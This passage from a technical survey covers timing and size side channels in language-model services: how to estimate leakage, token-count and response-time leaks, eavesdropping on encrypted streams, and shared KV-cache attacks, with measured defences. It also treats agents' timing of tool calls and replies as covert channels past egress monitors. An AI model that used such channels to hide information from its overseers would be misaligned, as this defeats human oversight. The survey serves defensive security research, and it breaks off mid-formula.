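The 1996 capacity stays the same even if the sender has feedback, meaning it can see when requests leave. But *Feedback Increases the Capacity of Queues with Bounded Service Times* (2023) proves that full feedback increases capacity whenever there is a limit on how long a job can take. Real servers usually have such a limit, for instance a cap on tokens combined with a timeout.

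Sundaresan and Verdú (2006), in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels*, gave a simpler proof of the exponential result and found that two senders who share such a server can't together exceed the capacity for one, even if they cooperate. Sundaresan and Verdú could only bound the capacity of several servers working in parallel, but they showed that two or three servers can carry significantly more than one, and that the capacity is infinite with unlimited servers. Language-model servers process many customers' requests together, so the single-server model doesn't fit them well and 0.53 bits is not a safe estimate of their capacity.

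This channel model best fits an agent that decides when to send tool calls through a shared service. An AI model that only answers questions can't choose when the questions arrive, though it may be able to delay its replies. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* (Ferrante, Quek and Win) studies that kind of channel, in which requests arrive at random and the sender can only add delays. It derives upper and lower bounds on capacity for queues in general, and the exact capacity when service times are exponentially distributed.

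### Estimating a leak from measurements

Nobody has a formula for how a particular model's delay depends on a particular file, so a tester has to run the system repeatedly on known inputs and record the observable each time. The tester then counts how often each input occurs with each observation and calculates the mutual information from those frequencies.

Suppose a tester asks a yes-or-no model the same question 100 times about file A and 100 times about file B, and sorts the delays into short and long. These numbers are invented:

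| | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
| File A | 70 | 30 |
| File B | 40 | 60 |

Overall, 55% of the delays are short, so $H(Y) = H(0.55) = 0.993$ bits, where $H(0.55)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Once the file is known, the average uncertainty about the delay is $\tfrac12[H(0.7) + H(0.4)] = 0.926$ bits. The difference, 0.067 bits, is the estimated leak per reply.

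Two categories are coarse, so a tester can use more. *A Statistical Side-Channel Risk Model for Timing Variability in Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) divides timings into more bins and applies the same formula. Unlike a comparison of averages, mutual information picks up any kind of dependence. If file A always took about 10 seconds, while file B took 5 or 15 equally often, the averages would be about the same but the delay would still reveal the file.

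More bins also make a statistical problem worse. Mutual information can't be negative, so chance differences between the rows of the table always look like a leak and never cancel out. The usual remedy is the Miller-Madow correction. For a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns based on $N$ runs, it subtracts

$$\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

bits. In the example this is 0.004 bits, which lowers the estimate to 0.063. If the tester had sorted the same 200 delays into 100 bins, the correction would be 0.36 bits, several times the leak itself. It is also only an approximation, and a poor one when most cells of the table hold just one or two runs.

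Even after a correction, a small measured leak may be due to chance. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on defending operating systems against timing channels, checks for this with a shuffle test. The program randomly reassigns the recorded timings to the inputs, which destroys any real connection, and recalculates the mutual information. Repeating this 100 times gives a range of values that chance alone can produce. The researchers count the original value as a leak only if it lies above the 95% limit. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) uses a similar simulated limit.

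For the 200 runs in the table, the limit would be about 0.014 bits, so the estimate of 0.067 bits is clearly a leak. With the same percentages from only 40 runs, the estimate would still be 0.067 bits but would not exceed the limit, so a test that finds no leak may have had too few runs.

### Why accuracy misleads

An observer's accuracy in guessing the secret is simpler to report. In the example, someone who guesses "A" after a short delay and "B" after a long one is right 65% of the time. A common shortcut converts an accuracy $a$ into a capacity of $1 - H(a)$. Here it gives 0.066 bits, which is nearly right because the files were equally common and the two kinds of error happened at similar rates.

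The shortcut can greatly overstate the leak when some secrets are much more likely than others. If 99% of the files contain nothing of interest, an observer who always guesses "nothing" is 99% accurate without looking at the delay. The shortcut would give a leak of 0.92 bits, although the secret contains only 0.08 bits of information.

Accuracy can also hide a leak. Suppose that 10% of files concern an employee under investigation, and that long delays occur for 40% of those files and 10% of the rest. A long delay then raises the probability of an investigation from 10% to 31%. This is still below half, so the observer's best guess is always "no investigation", and its accuracy is 90% whether or not the observer can measure delays. The mutual information is 0.04 bits, and an employee would have good reason to care about the increase in probability.

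Metere (2026) raises a further objection to the shortcut in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, which tests a monitor for agents' outgoing messages. Even when a defence has completely closed a channel, accuracy on a finite sample still varies slightly around 50%. The shortcut counts a deviation in either direction as a leak, so its average estimate for a closed channel is above zero. Direct calculation gives exactly zero if the decoder's output is constant.

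Metere calculates the mutual information between the hidden bits and the bits that a decoder recovers, so the result depends on the decoder. Decoding can lose information about the hidden bits but can't add any. A result of zero therefore rules out a leak to that decoder, but a better decoder might still recover information from the same delays. Calculating the mutual information between the hidden bits and the delays themselves avoids part of this problem.

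### Lower and upper bounds

Apart from sampling error, a measured leak is a lower bound on capacity, because the tester tried only certain inputs at certain frequencies and capacity is the maximum over all possible choices of both. Sorting delays into bins can also lower the measured leak, since it discards detail that an observer with a good clock would keep.

An upper bound comes from counting. Since

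$$I(X;Y) \le H(Y) \le \log_2 m,$$

an observable with $m$ possible values can't reveal more than $\log_2 m$ bits per use, whatever the inputs and however clever the sender. Metere bounds one channel this way: after software has set the average brightness of every outgoing image to one of eight levels, brightness can carry at most 3 bits per image. The bound holds only if the system itself limits the values. The tester's two categories in the table don't cap the leak at 1 bit, because the observer can still read the exact delay.

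Capacity has a weakness of its own as a safety limit, since it describes averages over many uses, and Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing it with a "small message criterion" for short secrets. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) makes a different objection, based on the time that a server takes to decrypt messages with RSA, a widely used encryption method. It finds that mutual information can be well below another measure, the logarithm of the factor by which an observation improves somebody's chance of guessing a secret. Maximal leakage is the largest value of that logarithm for any secret that affects the observable:

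$$\mathcal{L} = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x p(y\mid x).$$

For files A and B, the larger entry in each column is 0.7 for short delays and 0.6 for long ones, so $\mathcal{L} = \log_2(0.7 + 0.6) = \log_2 1.3 \approx 0.38$ bits, almost six times the mutual information. The factor of 1.3 means that the chance of guessing the file rises from 50% to 65%. Like mutual information, maximal leakage can't exceed $\log_2 m$, so a limit based on counting the possible values applies to both measures.

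## What do response time and token counts reveal?

Total response time and total token count each give an observer one number per reply. That number can vary with the length of the visible answer and the amount of hidden reasoning, so it can differ between inputs even when all the answers are equally short. If an operator fixes the length of both the answer and the hidden reasoning, only input processing and server load can still change the delay.

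Researchers have directly measured leaks mainly when answers vary in length. For hidden reasoning before a short answer, they have measured how the token count relates to difficulty and errors, but not how many bits it reveals about a confidential file. When the lengths of both the reasoning and the answer are fixed, the closest measurement concerns images.

### Answers of varying length

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) introduced the output token count as a side channel. In the paper, an observer on the network between a user and a language model sees only the sizes of the encrypted request and reply and the time between them. The observer also knows what the application does and has learned how it behaves by using it as an ordinary customer.

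In the first test, a user asks for translations from English, and the secret is the target language. Token counts depend on the language because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has a vocabulary that favours strings common in its training data. A frequent English word may be a single token, while a word from a less common language breaks into several. With tokenizers designed around English, some languages need up to 13 times as many tokens as English.

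Zhang and colleagues calculated the bytes of output per token and the bytes of output per byte of input. The second ratio helps because the same sentence takes up more space in some languages than in others. They measured both ratios for 1,000 sentences in each language, then tried to identify the language of a user who had sent 50 requests. They tested three multilingual models, first with the exact token count and then with only the response time. For the response-time test, they put the user's machine in Ohio and the model in Oregon. The table gives the average precision, which is how often a guess of a given language was right.

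| Model | Exact token count | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| M2M100 | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| MBart50 | 80.6% | 81.3% |

Random guesses among the nine to twelve languages would be right about one time in ten. Response time worked as well as token count because these models take nearly the same time for every token. On a local machine, the correlation between token count and response time was at least 0.987, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

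The observer needs to see many requests to reach these success rates. With Tower, precision rose from 48% after one request to 66% after ten. The observer always recognised Chinese, Russian and Korean in Tower's output but confused Romance languages with one another. Both ratios use message sizes as well as the count or the time, so an observer with only the total time would learn less.

The second test is closer to a restricted output. A model chooses one of two labels and then explains its choice, and the observer tries to work out the label. Zhang and colleagues used 12 such tasks. In one, the model judges whether two arguments take similar positions. Google's Gemma2-9B wrote longer explanations when it answered "not similar". This difference comes from how the model writes, not from the tokenizer.

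The observer guesses one label if the token count is above a threshold and the other if it is below. The threshold rises with the length of the input. The worked examples that developers often put in a prompt affected the result. When the examples for both labels had explanations of equal length, the observer was right 63% to 67% of the time with Gemma2-9B, compared with 50% by chance. Examples that exaggerated the model's usual difference in explanation length between labels raised accuracy to about 79%, and examples that opposed this difference lowered accuracy to 55%. One task leaked almost nothing under any of these conditions.

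OpenAI's GPT-4o was harder to attack through timing because Zhang and colleagues could reach it only over the internet, on servers busy with other customers. The correlation between token count and response time fell to 0.370. Most of the variation came from the servers, where the time per token varied more than twofold, while network delay varied by about 30%. The researchers sent their own requests to track the server load and corrected for it. They then identified the label 74.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% in their main test with exact token counts.

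The tests used equal numbers of each label and a threshold that kept the two error rates similar, so converting accuracy into bits is reasonable. A success rate of 67% corresponds to roughly 0.08 bits per reply, 74.7% to 0.18 bits and 86.9% to 0.44 bits. These bits all concern the label, which the person who asked the question receives anyway, so the leak matters if someone else must not learn the answer. A manager who receives "yes" would want to know what else the delay reveals about the file, which this experiment doesn't measure.

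### Evening out the length

Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest defence on three tasks that leaked heavily, replacing "Provide an explanation" in the prompt with "Provide a 60-word explanation". The observer's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% with GPT-4o, but rose slightly with Gemma2-9B, from 79.3% to 80.3%. A prompt can't enforce a length, so a model's usual length patterns may persist.

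For translation, Zhang and colleagues proposed padding every reply to match the language that needs the most tokens and the one that needs the most bytes. Delaying the faster replies would add an average of 93% to response time with Tower, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, and about 13% with the other two models, whose token counts are more even. Hiding text size would require a further 67% of padding for Tower and 108% for the others. A tokenizer that treats languages equally would remove the cause, but changing the tokenizer usually means retraining the model from scratch, and they left the effect on translation quality for future work.

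If a designer can forbid explanations altogether, a simpler option is to limit each reply to a label and make every label one token long, so that the visible length reveals nothing.

### Secrets that nobody asked about

In the tests above, the length depended on the answer. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that it can also depend on a secret unrelated to the question. They gave six models a random digit, told them to protect it, and sent them ordinary requests taken from real conversations. A program trained on the lengths of the replies identified the digit in 22.5% of 80 test cases with GPT-5.4 nano and 68.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other models fell in between, and random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

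Fairoze and colleagues then deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. This hardly changed the results, so the models weren't simply writing the secret down. When they trained the same program on shuffled labels, its accuracy stayed close to chance. The test is limited because the program had seen all ten possible secret digits during training. An observer would need similar training on replies from the same model.

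The models in this experiment wrote free text. Limiting them to a short list of permitted answers would stop the visible length from varying, but the secret might still affect the length of any hidden reasoning. Fairoze and colleagues recorded hidden reasoning only to calculate the cost of their queries. The Claude models and GPT-5.4 nano produced no hidden reasoning on these requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about eight times as many hidden tokens as visible ones.

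### Timing a neighbour's model

An observer can time a reply without access to the network connection. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the observer uses a different GPU on the same physical server as the model. While the model generates text, it writes to the server's main memory, which slightly slows the observer's reads. The duration of the slowdown indicates the length of the reply.

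When the experimenters fixed the reply lengths in advance, the observer's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual lengths. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model determined the lengths. Both results apply only when the observer could tell where one reply ended and the next began. Across three larger models, this worked in six of nine fresh runs.

The same durations sometimes revealed whether the model had refused a request, because a refusal is often much shorter than a full answer. With a small Qwen model, the observer's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on refusals and on answers) was 95.5%. With a larger Qwen model, it was 65% and 82% in two runs, and the observer failed in a third run. The observer learned nothing from Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

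The leak also depends on how the server uses its memory. It appeared when a model kept part of its data in main memory and wrote to it steadily. A production setup using the serving software vLLM and LMCache, which writes in short bursts, produced no detectable leak. Assigning the two customers to separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal. Overlapping requests also hindered the observer, so Song and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on requests with pauses between them.

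### Short answers after hidden reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the number of tokens it uses to produce a single letter can vary widely. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, hidden reasoning made up as much as 97.9% of some models' output.

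Providers differ in how much they disclose about hidden reasoning. OpenAI reports a separate count of reasoning tokens with each response. Google, like OpenAI, charges for hidden tokens, according to documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). Some providers give no separate figure, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested many models on an economics exam, logged hidden tokens only where the provider reported them. When the answer is short, the total output count is usually enough to estimate the amount of reasoning. If the bill lists 1,600 output tokens and the answer is one number, nearly all of them must be reasoning.

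Customers can't check these counts. *CoIn* (2025) and *Token Inflation* (2026) warn that a provider could overstate them to charge more. Even inaccurate counts can leak information. If a provider inflated every count by 20%, an observer could still tell long replies from short ones.

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) shows that a model can do very different amounts of hidden work to produce answers of the same form. Moon tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are all integers from 0 to 999. At a low effort setting, the model answered two problems from 2025 with about 10 billed tokens each, too few to include any reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest, which took place after the model's training data ended, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens, although the visible replies were still short. Moon suggests that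 the model may have remembered the older answers. If so, the token count reveals whether the model had already seen the input.

More often, a high count means that the question was hard. *GIM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, found that average token use rises roughly exponentially with a question's difficulty for essentially every model tested. Length also depends on subject matter. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 typically reasons for longer about mathematics and grammar than about safety questions. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) examined dilemmas in content moderation, where a decision can be as short as "remove" or "keep". It measured a model's effort by the length of its reasoning, much as psychologists use people's response times. In the personnel example, a long delay before "no" could therefore suggest that the file contained something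 the model had to weigh.

The token count also gives some indication of whether the answer is right. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small reasoning models answer each of 150 mathematics problems ten times, then compared replies to the problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Wrong replies were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right replies to the same problem for one model, and 5,910 tokens longer for the other. At 20 milliseconds a token, that is a difference of almost two minutes, which an observer could probably detect from response time alone.

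*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found a smaller gap in a counting task whose answer is an integer. On lists too long for a model to count reliably, correct answers used a median of about 2,100 reasoning tokens and wrong answers used 2,700. Replies without an integer used a median of 6,400, mostly because the model ran into the token limit.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, linked this pattern to the training that teaches models to reason. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes that link. Across eight models on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, it calculated the probability that length correctly ranks a right answer against a wrong one, where chance is 0.5. The average was 0.872 for models with reasoning training and 0.878 for models without it.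 When the researchers applied a rule based on length to other kinds of question, its score fell by between 0.079 and 0.220. *U-Space* (2026) adds that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap too much for length to determine whether an individual answer is right.

These studies show that the length of hidden reasoning depends on the input, which is a precondition for a leak. They don't measure the size of any leak, because none of them varied a secret while holding the question and the permitted answers constant.

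### Repeating the question

How much a token count leaks also depends on how much it varies when the same query is repeated. Chen and colleagues sent identical queries repeatedly and found that the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most providers offer no way to fix the random choices a model makes, so customers can't remove this variation themselves.

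Models differ in what causes the variation. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 may solve a problem briefly on one attempt and struggle with it at length on the next. QwQ and Qwen3, two models from Alibaba, reason at more consistent length. That length largely reflects each model's general tendency and has little to do with how easily it solves the problem, so a steady token count is not necessarily informative.

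Random variation hides a secret only from someone with few observations. Suppose that a model typically uses twice as many tokens for file B as for file A, and that random variation has a standard deviation of one doubling, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An observer who sees one count can identify the file 69% of the time. Someone who can ask the same question nine times and average the logarithms will be right 93% of the time, provided that the runs are independent. (These numbers are invented, but the improvement from 48% to 82.5% in the translation test came from pooling observations in a similar way.)

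A token limit doesn't make the count constant. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,319 answers in which raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased average use by only 2.9 tokens, because most replies ended well before either limit. It also warns developers not to assume that a model will keep precisely to a reasoning budget stated in the prompt. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) set budgets through the provider's own controls, but found that these also control token use less directly than they appear to, and so measured actual use instead.

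### Fixed answers and no hidden reasoning

Some models let a customer turn reasoning off, and the output token count then doesn't vary if every answer is a single token. In July 2026, however, Moon found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejected a request to disable its reasoning.

Even when the number of output tokens is constant, input processing time can vary. *Shape and Substance* (2026) studied models that run on a user's own machine and accept images. Such a model may divide an image into more or fewer patches depending on the image's proportions, so the running time reveals its shape. Always processing the maximum number of patches would remove the difference in time, but would increase the delay for portrait images by about 126%. A faster alternative is to give up some of the image's detail.

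For text, the corresponding variable is prompt length. Zhang and colleagues found that processing the prompt took negligible time compared with writing a translation or an explanation. That doesn't apply to a one-token answer, where processing the prompt is most of the computation.

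## What do encrypted streams and shared caches reveal?

Most chat services stream their replies because models generate text slowly and users like to start reading at once. An observer can then record the size and timing of every packet, rather than only a total delay or token count. A few paragraphs of text can produce hundreds of these measurements.

Somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the user's internet provider, can't read those packets. The connection uses TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". But the ciphers that TLS normally uses don't round a message up to a standard length. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain,

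$$\text{size of encrypted message} = \text{size of original message} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If every message has the same formatting around its text, and one encrypted message is three bytes longer than another, its text is normally three characters longer. Encryption also does nothing to change when the server sends each message. Neither fact is a flaw in TLS, whose job is to protect the contents.

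### Token lengths

In early 2024 many AI assistants sent each token as soon as the model produced it, either alone or together with all the text before it. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues pointed out in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that in both cases the packet sizes revealed the number of characters in every token.

Many different texts fit the same sequence of lengths. A sentence with one blank for a four-letter noun and another for a five-letter noun has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. But assistants' wording is predictable, especially at the start of a reply, where they often use stock phrases. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model on GPT-4's replies to guess the text from the lengths, then tested it on 10,000 replies that were not in its training data.

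For the opening segment of a reply, typically its first sentence, the guess was on the right topic 53% of the time, very close to the real text 27% of the time, and exactly right 13% of the time. Over entire replies, it was on the right topic 38% of the time and very close to the real text 9% of the time.

The standard for "the right topic" was loose. A guess passed if its similarity to the real sentence scored above 0.5, where 1 means the same meaning. One passing guess was about foods that help with weight loss, while the real sentence was about foods that help with mental focus. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about diet but would be wrong about the reason.

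The attack also depended on suitable training data. The success rate on opening segments fell from 53% to 28% when the conversations covered subjects outside the training data, and to 5% when the researchers trained their model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies. The attack was also less successful when tokens were grouped. The success rate was 18% on OpenAI's interface for developers, which sent tokens in pairs, compared with 38% for ChatGPT in a browser at a quiet time of day.

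Weiss and colleagues told the vendors about the leak in February 2024, and most vendors fixed their systems within a month. The researchers suggested adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the complete reply at once. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, chose padding and added a string of random length to each piece of a reply.

### Speculative decoding

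Padding hides the size of a packet but not when the server sent it. The timing depends on the text if the server uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks the draft in one pass, which takes much less time than generating the same tokens one by one. The large model keeps everything before the first token it rejects and replaces that token. The small model then drafts again from there.

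If the large model accepts all five tokens of a draft, they appear almost together. If it rejects the first one, the same amount of work yields a single token. Predictable text therefore arrives in bursts and surprising text more slowly, so an observer can use the timing to estimate roughly how predictable the reply was at each point.

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) measured the leak from speculative decoding and four related methods on a server run by the researchers. After several exchanges between user and model, timing alone was enough to distinguish conversations about medical advice from those about programming 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method.

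Carlini and Nasr then tested commercial services. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long on easy requests as on hard ones. The April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy ones, which suggests that OpenAI had adopted a method of this kind. With GPT-3.5, they could distinguish requests for the first 50 numbers from requests for 50 random numbers with 94.7% accuracy.

Using timing alone, Carlini and Nasr's attack was only 60% accurate against Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, because the server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which disturbed the timing pattern. Packet sizes revealed how many tokens each packet held, and combining them with timing raised the accuracy to 100%.

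These were choices between two known requests, which is far easier than working out what somebody is writing about. Using both timing and packet sizes on the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr could tell a medical question from a programming question about 80% of the time, and could identify which of ten languages the user was writing in about half the time. Within a month, their accuracy with GPT-3.5 had dropped to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model, but it held steady with Claude.

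An observer who can influence the questions learns more. In another test on the researchers' own server, an observer who never saw the model's yes-or-no reply could tell from the delay before the second token whether a guess at the first digit of a hidden number was right. This worked 97% of the time with a small model and 99% with a larger one.

In a study of medical and financial applications, Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) predicted private attributes from encrypted traffic. Their accuracy was 71% to 92% on a server running the open-source software vLLM, and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT. An accuracy of 50% is no better than random guessing if an attribute has two possible values, but well above chance if it has ten.

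How much leaks also depends on the drafting method. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) identified users' queries with up to 77.6% accuracy for the EAGLE method and about 100% for REST. With methods that predict tokens from a store of existing text, the traffic also leaked confidential text from the store at more than 25 tokens a second.

As a defence, Carlini and Nasr had the server send exactly one token at fixed intervals, or an empty message if no token was ready. An interval of 10 milliseconds caused almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. An interval of 80 milliseconds increased traffic by less than 10% but delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Sending at fixed intervals removes the pattern within the stream but still reveals how long the stream lasts, unless the server keeps sending empty messages after the reply ends.

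### Finding one topic among many

A real eavesdropper usually has to pick out a rare subject from a lot of unrelated traffic. McDonald and Bar Or tested this on 28 models from major providers, using the legality of money laundering as the sensitive subject. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it and sent each one 100 times to every model, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained programs to recognise the subject from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

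The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, with recall, the share of conversations about the subject that the program flags. Random guessing would score about 50% and a perfect program 100%. Thirteen models scored 98% or higher (the paper's text gives 17, but its results table shows 13). The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes contributed most to these scores. With timing alone, the best score for each model was between 58% and 85%.

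McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. They projected that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, but their test was too small to establish that. When they required the program to catch half of the target conversations, precision for several models fell from 100% straight to 10.5%, which is what one false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated test questions would produce.

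The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 13 in 10,000 even though there were no false alarms in 2,300 questions. At that rate, an eavesdropper could face dozens of false alarms for every conversation correctly flagged. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections. On the other hand, accuracy was still improving as they added training data, and they didn't test what an eavesdropper could learn from a long conversation or several conversations by the same person.

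The researchers began telling providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had defences in place by the end of August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added an "obfuscation" field containing random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, and Microsoft copied this for the models on its Azure service. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never answered.

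McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding, as used on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

They tested the padding on live traffic and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. GPT-4o mini was an unfavourable case; for most of the other models they tried, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and still scored 99%. Dummy packets don't slow the text, but they double or triple the traffic.

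Microsoft judged that the remaining risk on Azure was no longer practical, despite a score of 92.9%. That is reasonable for an eavesdropper looking for a rare subject. Azure's GPT-4o mini had a similar score, 93.4%, in the main experiment, before Azure added padding. In that experiment, an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations would have had a projected precision of only 2.3%, so nearly every alarm would have been false. The same score would be more worrying if the observer only had to work out which of two or three known subjects a conversation was about.

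### What survived the fixes

A model provider's padding does not necessarily protect the people who use the model. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying language models and found full protection in only one, the vendors' own chat sites, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which grouped tokens and padded packets to several thousand bytes. Developer interfaces usually only grouped a few tokens.

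The gap in protection was widest when another company built its own chat site on top of a protected model. The company's server received padded or grouped data, unpacked it and passed the tokens to the user one at a time, so an eavesdropper near the user saw the unprotected stream. Padding that last link means changing the format in which the site receives its text, which popular software for building such sites didn't support.

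Zhang, Wu and colleagues used medical and legal questions to test whether they could identify which of ten topics a conversation was about. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Deployment | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat site, one token per packet | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's developer interface, one to three tokens per packet | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o's developer interface, about two tokens per packet | 73% | 81% |
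| Another company's chat site built on GPT-4o | 92% | 89% |

For GPT-4o, much of the protection from grouping disappeared once a second company's site split the groups up again.

Padding hides token lengths but not the number of tokens that arrive together. With DeepSeek, which predicts several tokens at once, that number alone identified the medical topic 73% of the time and the legal topic 54% of the time. With GPT-4o it was useless, and accuracy fell to 10% or 11%. The benefit of padding therefore depends on how the server generates text. Adding up to 20% dummy packets lowered accuracy by an average of only two percentage points. With half as many dummy packets as real ones, accuracy fell to between 17% and 24% in four of the six tests. In the other two, on the chat site built on GPT-4o, it stayed above 80% and fell below 40% only when there were as many dummy packets as real ones.

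Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct whole conversations, including the user's question, and reported an average success rate of 95%. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its average similarity to the original was at least 50%, which was a low bar for the medical data because those questions followed a template. The most similar examples in their own collection already scored 0.94 for closeness in meaning, and reconstruction raised that to 0.96 at best. The legal questions varied more, and reconstruction raised their score from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. The legal replies gave stronger evidence because, in the most exposed deployment, the reconstructed text matched the original almost character for character.

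Fixes to a single signal keep falling short because an observer who loses one signal can use the others. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026) shows that packet sizes, timing, bursts and sending rates all carry related information. Rewording the prompts lowered the accuracy of identifying the model in use by its traffic from 93.2% to 69.5%, which leaves most of the signal in place.

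### How a shared cache leaks

The observers described so far needed access to the user's connection. But a shared cache can leak information to another customer, who only has to time replies to their own requests.

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. Servers therefore store the intermediate results from processing a prompt in a KV cache and reuse them for later prompts with the same beginning. The model then has less to compute, so its first token arrives sooner. The server can reuse results only up to the first token that differs, because the results for each token depend on all the tokens before it.

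*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how a server finds a match. It divides the prompt into blocks of tokens and gives each block a label, computed with a hash function $H$, which turns text of any length into a short code. Each label also depends on the one before:

$$h_0 = H(\text{block}_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{block}_j).$$

Two prompts that begin alike get the same labels until the first block in which they differ. With blocks of 16 tokens, prompts that share their first 100 tokens would match for six blocks, or 96 tokens. The formula includes nothing that identifies the customer, so prompts from different customers can match. If one customer's prompt is in the cache, a second customer who sends a prompt with the same beginning gets a quicker reply and can infer that somebody sent that beginning recently.

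Providers keep cached data for different lengths of time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists storage times of 5 minutes for Anthropic, 5 to 10 minutes for OpenAI, an hour by default for Google's Gemini, and hours to days for DeepSeek.

Observers can also use the cache to recover text they don't know, by testing possible continuations. In earlier experiments that Chu and colleagues summarise, this took roughly 110 to 300 requests per token and succeeded about 89% to 99% of the time. Yan and Zhang found that the risk grows with model size, because a larger model takes longer to process a prompt and so saves more time when it reuses earlier work. One method of finding a single hidden token succeeded 92% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), 33% on one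 with 8 billion and 6% on one with 1.8 billion.

Commercial services had this problem too. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared one cache among all their customers. After the researchers contacted them, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their caching practices.

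*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that by 2026 most providers kept a separate cache for each account or organisation. This separation protects customers only if each has their own account with the provider. Fahey investigated OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests from many customers to many providers. If the gateway sends all the requests under its own credentials, a provider may treat the gateway's customers as a single organisation and let them share a cache.

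### Defending a shared cache

The simplest defence is to give every customer a separate cache. A server can do this by including a secret value for each customer, called a salt, when it computes the first label. Each label depends on the previous one, so all the later labels also differ, and no customer can match another's blocks. This closes the channel between customers completely, provided the server keeps the salts separate. In tests by Yan and Zhang, attacks on isolated caches succeeded at most 1% of the time, no better than guessing.

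Isolation makes the server repeat work it has already done. Chu and colleagues found that it increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% for a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8% to 39% for one with 70 billion. The amount of repeated work depends on what customers send. In one collection of chats, 25% of the text repeated something another user had sent, compared with 9% in another.

Chu and colleagues tried to recover some of this lost speed with SafeKV, which shares only text it classifies as harmless. New text starts out private. The server checks it in the background, first with simple rules, such as patterns for telephone numbers, and then with a small language model. It sends difficult cases to the main model. If the text passes, other customers' requests can reuse the stored work.

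A sensitive passage becomes shared only if every check misses it, so the probability of a leak is the product of their error rates:

$$P_{\text{leak}} = \alpha_1 \cdot \alpha_{2\mid 1} \cdot \alpha_{3\mid 12},$$

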